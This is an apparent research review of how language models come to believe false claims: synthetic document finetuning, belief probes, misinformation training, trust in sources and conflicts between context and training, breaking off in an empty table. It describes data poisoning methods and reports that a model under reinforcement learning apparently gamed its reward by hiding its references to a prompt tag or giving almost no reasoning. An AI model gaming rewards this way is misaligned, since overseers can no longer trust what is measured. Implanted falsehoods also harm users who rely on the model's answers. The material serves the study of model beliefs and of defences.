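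The result for prompted models weakens the case for the probe as a measure of belief, because those models abandoned the same claims under scrutiny. An ordinary probe seems to detect what a model is treating as true at the moment, which may not be a lasting belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and that a probe trained on plain sentences may be unreliable when a model is in conversation.

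An adversarial probe is a stricter test. Its training examples, unlike an ordinary probe's, include planted claims, so it can find any direction that distinguishes them. The researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. They included the planted true claims to stop the probe from succeeding merely by recognising material from synthetic documents.

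This probe identified most of the planted false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe of this kind, at least, could not distinguish the claims it missed from genuine knowledge.

A model may believe a claim even if a probe can pick it out. Most people can tell what they learned last week from what they learned as children, without doubting either. Slocum and colleagues examined which features an adversarial probe relied on. Some related to falsehood, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have partly detected their tone. When the researchers left the planted true claims out of the probe's training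 data, it caught more of the false claims about earlier events, presumably because it could then use any trace of synthetic text.

The probe's failure to pick out a false claim doesn't prove that the model believes it. The probe could use only one direction in one layer of a fairly small model. For events after its training cutoff, Llama also had never learned a true version that could have conflicted with the false one.

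Another experiment suggests that the difference between asserting a claim and believing it has practical consequences. The researchers behind *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false facts in two ways. One dataset told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, while the other described a world in which it was true. For each fact they measured how far the truth still outranked the falsehood after training:

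$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(s_{\text{false}})}{\text{SD}(s_{\text{control}})},$$

where $s$ is a truth probe's score and the control statements are unrelated to the fact. Among the models told to assert a falsehood, those with more surviving belief in the truth were also more misaligned, meaning that they behaved worse in general. If the link is causal, teaching a model to say what it takes to be false does more harm than changing its mind. But this is a correlation across facts. The truth probably survives best when the falsehood is absurd, and training on absurd claims might do damage for other reasons.

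### Making a model believe its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove the difference between prompting and training by finetuning Qwen3-8B to believe any claim in a tagged part of its prompt. Its rate of belief in new claims rose from 9% to 86%. The 86% excludes any answer that named the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. A model that knowingly follows its prompt will often mention it, so this standard rules out the most obvious kind of role-play.

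The beliefs were still weaker than those from ordinary SDF. In one test, the user asked whether a claim was accurate, then asked the model to reconsider, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. On a set of 80 claims, the original Qwen3-8B held to the false claim through both challenges in 0.6% of conversations, and the finetuned model did so in 47%. Models each trained on a single claim held to it more often, both on a similar test and on questions that assumed the true version.

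To raise the figures, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded answers that followed the claim without naming the prompt. This raised the share of claims that survived both rebuttals to 55%, and the model matched ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost identical to the measure of belief, so, as they warn, the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before.

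Their early attempts show how easily this can go wrong. One version of the reward gave credit for indirect references to the prompt. The model followed the false claim 95% of the time, but when it was asked directly about new claims, 78% to 93% of the answers that followed the claim cited the prompt. In another run, the model got a perfect score by producing almost no reasoning.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for a measure they had not trained against. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words those activations push its output towards. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They took one measurement just after the model had read the claim.

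| Model | Claim it has just read | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | The false claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | False claims planted in other models | 0.324 |
| Finetuned to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Finetuned to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The model finetuned to believe the tag reacted to a false claim inside it as it did to a true one. This is encouraging, but the same training also reduced the reading for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less inclined to flag falsehoods in general. The readings also did not predict which claims would survive the rebuttals before reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.03), though they did to some extent afterwards (−0.37). A model that treats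 the tag as an order might never assess the claim, which would also produce a low reading.

The result was less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After similar training, it followed new claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of cases. Most of its apparent belief is therefore explicit compliance with the tag.

### Spread to related beliefs

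Someone who comes to believe a claim should also find related claims more likely. A probing experiment on two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, measured this for three egregious falsehoods. For each falsehood, it compared, before and after SDF, the average probability the probe gave to the claim itself, to 20 statements that the claim should make more likely, and to the negations of those statements. For example, if astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025.

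| Planted claim | Weights | The claim | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | 3 billion | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8 billion | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3 billion | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| | 8 billion | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
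| | 8 billion | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |

The related statements became more likely in all three cases in the smaller model, but clearly did so only for arithmetic in the larger one. Readings for unrelated statements also changed in the smaller model and mostly stayed the same in the larger one, so some of the smaller model's apparent spread to related statements may be a loss of precision.

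The starting values are a reason not to read these probabilities literally. Before any training, the probe on the smaller model gave a probability of 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic results depend on where you are, and 0.94 to an invented discovery. The model is unlikely to have held either view so firmly. The probe may have responded to how natural the sentences sounded.

Training on the falsehoods also blurred the general line between truth and falsehood. In the larger model, the gap between the average readings for plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Two neutral datasets left it almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the text need not be false to have this effect. Among the related statements and negations, those with the most extreme starting values moved furthest. We might have expected firm beliefs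 to resist change, but the blurring could account for part of this movement. (Unrelated statements did not show the same pattern.)

Results on real-world subjects are also mixed. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that SDF about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's attitude on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. Slocum and colleagues had much more success with practical tasks, but they tested whether the model used a specific fact, whereas an attitude to factory farming does not require any particular action.

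### From answers to decisions

Much of the evidence so far concerns whether a model will give a false answer and defend it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model's answer predicts its decisions that depend on that answer. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They also trained matching control models on the same statements with the correct capitals.

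The models then took part in a guessing game. A simple program has eight city cards and must pick the capital of a country. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about a group of four cities, and the model never sees the whole board. Take a board for France with Paris, Berlin, Madrid, Rome, Oslo, Cairo, Lima and Tokyo:

| Is the capital of France one of these? | Answer if it is Paris | Answer if it is Berlin |
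|---|---|---|
| Paris, Madrid, Cairo, Tokyo | yes | no |
| Berlin, Madrid, Lima, Tokyo | no | yes |
| Paris, Berlin, Cairo, Lima | yes | yes |
| Oslo, Cairo, Lima, Tokyo | no | no |
| Paris, Madrid, Oslo, Lima | yes | no |
| Berlin, Madrid, Oslo, Cairo | no | yes |
| Paris, Berlin, Oslo, Tokyo | yes | yes |

Each city has its own pattern of answers, and any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single mistake never changes the choice. Berlin can beat Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin's pattern on at least three of the four questions where the two cities differ, or on two if the model's confidence in its answers breaks the tie in Berlin's favour. Inconsistent answers can also lead the program to a third city. For example, if the model answers yes to all four of those questions and answers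 the rest correctly, Madrid ties with Paris and Berlin.

Models trained on a false capital preferred it to the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In the game, the same training raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

| Model | Direct preference for the false capital | False choices in the game, true training | False choices in the game, false training | Right choices, true training | Right choices, false training |
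|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The game's tolerance of mistakes explains only part of this gap. On single questions whose answers differed between the two capitals, the falsely trained Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fit the false capital 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the truthfully trained versions. In the direct tests, the model completed sentences much like those in its training, while in the game it had to use the fact in an unfamiliar form. By the standard of the oven code, these models had mostly learned to repeat the claim. This doesn't contradict the better results from SDF, because Tian and Rizoiu trained on short, templated statements rather than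 varied documents.

A model could also answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen2.5 models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. In the smaller model, training on the false statements changed a right choice to the false capital on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards came from these cases. In the larger model, 12 of 18 did. The direct test recorded only which capital scored higher, so it did not show how much the true capital's lead had shrunk. In the smaller model, that lead fell from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale in such cases.

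### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real falsehood from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, when Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken various legal actions against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

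The model trained on the misleading posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 included the false figure of 183, and others had 13, 18 or 133, so a fact-checker searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out what taught the model the story. When passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", the model claimed there had been arrests in 58% of its answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% if they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but referred to charges never led to such claims, although the model often repeated the number. The two errors are therefore separable, and a model can learn a false description of events from a text whose figures are right.

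With further training, the model also gave the false figure of 183 less often, but its decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers asked how many people police had charged and checked whether each answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Between an early and a late stage of training, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on these checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The model seems to have kept the impression that the number was large. The posts don't explain all the errors, since models trained on neutral text, without any of the posts, were wrong on 68 of 96 checks and often answered 133.

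Training a model on the truth may not correct decisions affected by a falsehood it learned earlier. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on text in which false capitals replaced the true ones, then trained it on the true capitals. Afterwards, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but it led the program to the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than chance. A control model that had never learned the false capitals led the program to the right card on 88.4% of boards after the same correction.

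The program picked the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so a hidden belief in them does not explain this failure. The corrected model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random, even on questions with the same answer for the true and the false capital. It had apparently lost the ability to use the facts in this form. Correction did no such damage when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. In that case, the model still chose the right card on 82.7% of boards.

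## Do models learn less from text they have reason to distrust?

The false statements about capitals and the misleading bushfire posts contained no sign that they were unreliable, but falsehoods on the web often do. A conspiracy theory may appear on an anonymous message board, full of spelling mistakes, or in an article that debunks it. Most readers would give such a claim little weight, and by Bayes' rule a model should do the same, since testimony from an unreliable source has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But pretraining penalises a wrong prediction equally whether the text comes from a message board or an encyclopedia. Experiments have given seemingly conflicting results on whether models learn to discount unreliable text anyway.

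### Learning which source to trust

The idea that models might learn less from text they have reason to distrust comes largely from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which first appeared in 2023. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people. In the questions, they replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings such as "xyz". Separate training texts, called definitions, each linked an alias to a name and began with one of two tags. The tags were also random strings, so they meant nothing to the model at first.

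In the first stage of training, the model saw about 1,000 definitions with each tag, along with questions and answers about the aliases. For one tag, the answers were always true of the person in the definition. For the other, they were always false. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases. In this example, "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "zxcvbn" the unreliable one:

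| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | zxcvbn abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, answers | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | zxcvbn qwe Curie |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

The model was better at working out facts about an alias, such as that bgn or qwe was a scientist, when the alias's definition had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because that stage contained no questions, and the model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed what the model later learned from a definition. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned something about how to learn without a training procedure designed for that purpose.

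They describe the difference as small but significant across 20 repetitions, each with new tags and aliases. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew with model size. We should expect this, because a model can only detect that a definition is unreliable if it has learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and, weakly, in a very small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle.

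A source's good record could also make its errors more believable. In one variation, the reliable tag was sometimes attached to false definitions and the unreliable tag to true ones. When the tags were correct 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions tagged as reliable more than true definitions tagged as unreliable, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false definitions.

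One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, the researchers marked some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. The model was better at giving the names behind aliases defined with this new tag than behind those defined with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to distrust one tag, and also made it learn somewhat less from the other. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

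*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a much clearer preference in a much larger model, the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3. The training text described 60 invented chatbots, and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, disagreed about what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unattributed descriptions that supported one source or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the unattributed descriptions had always supported TechNews, the model gave TechNews's account 98% of the time. The figure was 100% at 90% support, 92% at 75%, and 60% when the two sources had equal support. These figures can't be compared directly with the Pythia results, because here the model had to choose between two accounts and only had to recall a description. The researchers also tested whether the model would act on the more reliable source's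 description, but their early results were inconclusive.

### How a tag could affect learning

A model can memorise a definition without using it to answer questions. Training on a definition moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on that definition, which is opposite to the gradient. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias. In the simplest form of training, a small step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

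$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, g_d \cdot g_q.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning that bgn is Darwin also makes the model more likely to answer "scientist" when asked what bgn did. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly and its answer to that question will barely change.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, using definitions that the model had not yet seen. The gradients were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, as this explanation requires. The cause of this difference is less clear. It may be training on small batches, which tends to favour weights for which the gradients of different examples agree. The effect of the tags did weaken as the researchers increased the batch size, and it practically disappeared when they put all the data into a single batch. But with larger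 batches the model also did worse on every kind of question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Another possible explanation, compatible with this one, is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways. In the first stage, it would learn to retrieve definitions with the reliable tag because they help it answer questions. It would then store new definitions with that tag in a form it can already retrieve. The researchers tested part of this idea by training probes on the model's activations while it processed a question. The probes could not predict which tag the alias's definition had used, or even whether the alias had a definition. Any distrust therefore seems to take effect when the model learns the definition. The model probably does not recall the tag when it answers and then use it to decide whether to trust the definition.

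*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as a kind of inference, where the model hypothesizes that a source is reliable because this would explain other training data. Similarly, the model may have learned that one tag means something like "is" and the other "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation insightful but doubt that it explains much, because nothing in the training required the model to apply those meanings to new aliases.

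In another experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and trained the model on definitions that contained "is" or "is not" instead of a random tag. When the definition used "is", the model was better at naming the person behind an alias, but no better at answering questions about the person's life, such as which country they lived in. A model that had understood "qwe is not Curie" should not have used Curie's life to answer questions about qwe.

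### Doubtful sources and explicit warnings

In these experiments the model could learn from the training data which tag to distrust. Slocum and colleagues tested signs of unreliability that a model might already understand. They started with the documents they had used to plant false claims through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), and had Claude revise them in four ways:

- It replaced every invented person and institution with a real, well-known and credible one.
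- It replaced them all with believable fictional ones.
- It removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility.
- It replaced technical language with everyday language.

The first three changes had little or no effect on how strongly the model believed the claims. Everyday language weakened belief on some tests, especially when the model had to compare detailed descriptions of the true and false versions. Those descriptions were highly technical, so the model may have had less practice with their vocabulary. Switching to everyday language also made many documents more generic, which is another possible reason.

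The researchers next gave models a clearer reason for distrust than a believable fictional institute. They began every document with a notice calling it "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In a stronger version, they also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. In a third, they tried to make the warning more conspicuous by describing the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

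All of these notices weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false. The results were similar when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and put the notice at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply.

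Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated most sets of documents as highly synthetic, and often as nearly as synthetic as documents with a notice, when shown a sample of 40 documents about each claim. After training on a claim, the model rated the documents about it as more realistic than before, and for some of the more plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. If a model judges a source partly by whether it agrees with the source, training on an unreliable source can remove the model's grounds for distrusting it.

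Only the pretend training, in which a system prompt told the model to act as if the false claim were true, prevented belief in all the claims. When the researchers put a similar instruction at the top of documents rather than in conversations, it prevented belief in egregious claims and made the model much less likely to choose the false version over the true one, but it did not stop the model from learning the more plausible claims.

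Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the model adopt a role, and that the training then changes the role rather than what the model says in its own character. A simpler explanation may be that a model that has learned to follow system prompts would already give the false answers when told to, so the training conversations would be easy to predict and would change its weights little. By contrast, a notice that a document is false doesn't make the rest of the document much easier to predict, so the model still has to learn its contents.

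### Why the results differ

The results of both sets of experiments could be right. In the first, the model had good evidence about each tag, because about 1,000 definitions with the unreliable tag conflicted with the answers. In the second, no other training text contradicted the documents that carried a warning, so heeding the warnings would not have improved the model's predictions.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) makes a related point about retrieved documents. Source names appear throughout a model's training data, but training has never required the model to predict how reliable those sources are. The models it tested used information about where a document came from in 0% of cases when not asked to, and in 3% when asked. Other work on prompts is more mixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models prefer more credible sources when documents conflict, but two models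 in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) moved towards advice from a source described as 0% reliable.

Lack of practice in judging sources can't be the whole explanation, because familiar signs of reliability do affect what models learn when texts disagree. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting accounts of each one's birth, education and work. They put the two accounts in different styles, with five texts for each, and finetuned Llama 2 7B on both. The model gave the newspaper-style details a higher probability than the novel-style details in 63.9% of cases. Newspaper style also beat social media style (60.7%), and correct spelling beat poor spelling (59.5%). Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal. The result for newspapers and novels was nearly the same when the test sentences read like a novel, so the model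 was not just matching the style of the test sentences. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

Li and colleagues think models acquire such preferences by learning which kinds of text agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting accounts of people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of these people, they added neutral texts that usually supported the first group's accounts. The model then tended to favour that group's accounts of people without neutral texts too. When the two groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

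This would explain how a model could come to trust accurate sources without anyone identifying them. But the model relies on a source's agreement with other text, which indicates accuracy only when most of that text is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory or misunderstanding could also make the sources that repeat it seem reliable.

The amount of text probably matters a great deal as well. Li and colleagues set five texts against five, so even a slight preference could decide which account the model favoured. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 documents that all supported one side. A simple calculation shows how so many documents could hide the effect of a warning. Suppose again that the documents together add 40 to a claim's log-odds. Suppose also that a warning makes the model discount each document by three quarters. The documents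 then add only 10:

| Prior probability | Final probability without warnings | Final probability with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | more than 99% |
| 0.001% | almost 100% | 18% |

These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern in the experiment, where the warnings weakened belief only in the least plausible claims. A model could discount distrusted text heavily and still believe a plausible falsehood, because there was far more text than it needed to form the belief. The same may be true of the changes to people and institutions. A more sensitive test would add the warnings to only a few thousand documents, around the number at which belief first appears.

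The experiments also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions and 20 training runs. Slocum and colleagues compared results across a limited number of claims that varied widely in how easy they were to plant, so they could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. We can conclude from their work that credible names and warnings are weak protection against a large, consistent set of false documents, but not that models ignore such signs altogether.

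### Training with the source attached

If models can learn which sources to trust, developers could help by labelling the sources in the training data. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models normally pretrain on documents without metadata such as the web address, author or date. They therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial differences in style.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They did this for the first 90% of pretraining and left the names out for the last 10%, so that the models would also work without them. The models did not have to predict the domain names. They had 600 million to 8 billion weights, and most were trained on 160 billion tokens. This is realistic pretraining, though commercial developers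 use far more text.

The domain names made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion weights scored an average of 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same text without the names. The model without the names needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the names reduced the data needed by a third. On TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests, the names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But extra training without the names raised it to 37.8%, so this is little evidence that the names especially help truthfulness. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

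After this training, adding a domain name to the prompt could change how well a model answered. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no domain name, 53.6% with 4chan's, a message board known for offensive content, and 60.9% with that of Fact Monster, a trivia website. The model had evidently learned to associate different websites with different kinds of text. It may not have treated one site as more reliable than the other, since a trivia site also resembles a test more than a message board does.

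To test whether the meaning of the names mattered, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with its own random string. The average score was again 56.7%. As with Krasheninnikov's tags, a model can learn from the documents themselves what a meaningless label stands for. Labels that described a document's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or that the labels may simply help it organise what it learns, without any judgment of quality.

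The results in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) fit the second explanation better. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights and labelled some of the documents with a score for educational value, which is closer to a rating of quality than a web address is. With precise scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. Full web addresses worked about as well. But rounding the scores to whole numbers, which left three levels, removed the benefit. If the labels helped mainly by marking which documents were better, three levels should have helped at least a little. Detailed labels for topic and format also sped up training, though they do not rate quality.

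Training with metadata labels can also make a model worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text it is reading, according to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial languages. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping information about where news articles came from gives a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose right answer depends on the country. It suggests that labels for the type of source, such as books or web pages, could be useful in a similar way.

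These experiments mostly measure general ability, or whether a model picks the answer suited to a place. Researchers could test whether labels protect against falsehoods by pretraining a model on labelled text in which some sources are often wrong, then training it on new false claims from both reliable and unreliable sources and comparing how strongly it believes them. This would repeat the two stages of the alias experiment with realistic text.

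A more limited goal is for a model to remember where it learned a claim, so that a user can check the source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) attached an identifier to each training document for this purpose. The researchers tested the method on invented biographies in 100,000 documents. Even after they artificially enlarged the collection, it contained only 17.1 million tokens, slightly fewer than Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single false claim.

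## When a document contradicts what a model knows, which wins?

When a web page in a model's context contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. The best-known early experiments on these conflicts seem to disagree. In a 2021 experiment, models often ignored the passage they were given and kept their trained answers, but in a 2023 experiment they gave up those answers for almost any well-written passage. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models kept about 47% of their trained answers in the first experiment and abandoned about 96% in the second.

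### Swapped names and rewritten passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

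The models were versions of T5, an older Google model, which the researchers had finetuned to answer questions from passages. They used only questions that a model got right with the original passage, and measured its stubbornness as

$$M = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is how often it gave the original answer after the swap and $p_s$ how often it gave the substitute. The 47% is Jeripity Venkata's summary. Longpre and colleagues' own figures for original answers go up to 20% for a model finetuned on Google search questions, and up to 75% for one finetuned on questions about the news.

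Much of this stubbornness came from the finetuning. In one model, $M$ was 29.5% on questions from its own training data but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers it had not trained on. On the training questions, $M$ rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million weights) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). The researchers easily removed most of the stubbornness by adding passages with swapped names to the training data, which reduced the 29.5% to 2.6%.

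Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps were the problem. Replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" can produce a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, so everything except the name still describes Washington. They asked eight models questions without any passage, then had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentioned a royal palace there and a listing on the government's website.

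When all the evidence in the context supported the other answer, ChatGPT kept its own answer in only 3.7% of the cases where it chose a side, hence the 96%. GPT-4 kept its own in 8.9%. The same models tended to keep their own answers when the passages had swapped names, so newer models can't be the only reason for the difference. Coherence may not be the only reason either, because the rewritten passages also stated the answer more directly and included invented support for it.

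A passage that contradicts itself probably contains a mistake, so it is reasonable for a model to give it less weight. But coherence is poor evidence of accuracy now that a language model can write a coherent passage for any claim in seconds.

Without a passage, ChatGPT had answered only 45% of these questions correctly, so some of the passages that changed its answers were right, and the 96% is not an error rate. In one case, a model had named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it named the right one.

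Xie and colleagues then gave the models passages supporting their own answers and passages supporting conflicting ones. With one passage for each answer, ChatGPT kept its own 43% of the time and GPT-4 65%. With two for each, the figures rose to 63% and 75%. A model that was confident in its answer should keep it nearly every time when the evidence is evenly matched. By that standard these models gave up their answers too readily, though the researchers call the result confirmation bias. Some models were also influenced by things that aren't evidence, such as the order of the passages. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first, and 83% when that passage came second.

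Researchers constructed all of these conflicts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that direct conflicts are rare in documents from real searches, and that models reject these documents less often than experiments with artificial documents suggest.

### Small errors and large ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how wrong a document was, from slightly wrong to absurd. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered the answer in the document by different amounts. Altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value.

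One benchmark question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The benchmark's answer is 30 mg, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o used the document to correct its own error, but it also accepted a dose 50% above the maximum. It rejected the tenfold overdose, which a doctor would probably notice anyway.

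Across the benchmark, too, models adopted a document's claim less often the further it departed from the reference answer. They could even answer correctly when the change was absurd. Without a document, GPT-4o could not name a tennis player's doubles partner, Sandy Gumulya. It repeated the error when the document called her Sandra Gumulya, but gave her real name when the document called her "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

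(Some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. It gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which takes the best skaters more than twelve minutes.)

Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer a model gave without a document. For every 10-percentage-point increase in confidence, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the subject. A Bayesian reasoner would also show both effects. A model has no access to the true answer, so it can only judge how far a claim is from what it expects.

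Models differed in how well they chose between their own answer and the document's. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 61% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both adopted its answer 90% of the time. Claude Opus therefore rejected more false answers than GPT-4o without rejecting more correct ones.

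The whole gap between 90% and the lower figures could come from how plausible the documents seemed to the model, so it doesn't show that models recognise accurate documents. The 90% comes from questions the model had got wrong, where it was probably less confident, and the false documents included absurd ones that were easy to reject.

### A false sentence and an earlier answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations. A model may see only a document, see a document after stating its own answer, or have instructions about which source to use. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata asked five recent models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and paired each question with one false sentence in place of a document. For the obscure film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed, the sentence named David Nutter as the director.

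When the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time. In another version, Claude first answered the question without seeing the false sentence. It was then told in the next message that a new source disagreed, shown the false sentence and asked the question again. This time it gave the false answer 85.1% of the time. The table shows results separately for the questions with the least and most famous subjects (the bottom and top thirds by visits to their Wikipedia pages).

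| Model | False sentence alone, obscure | False sentence alone, famous | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
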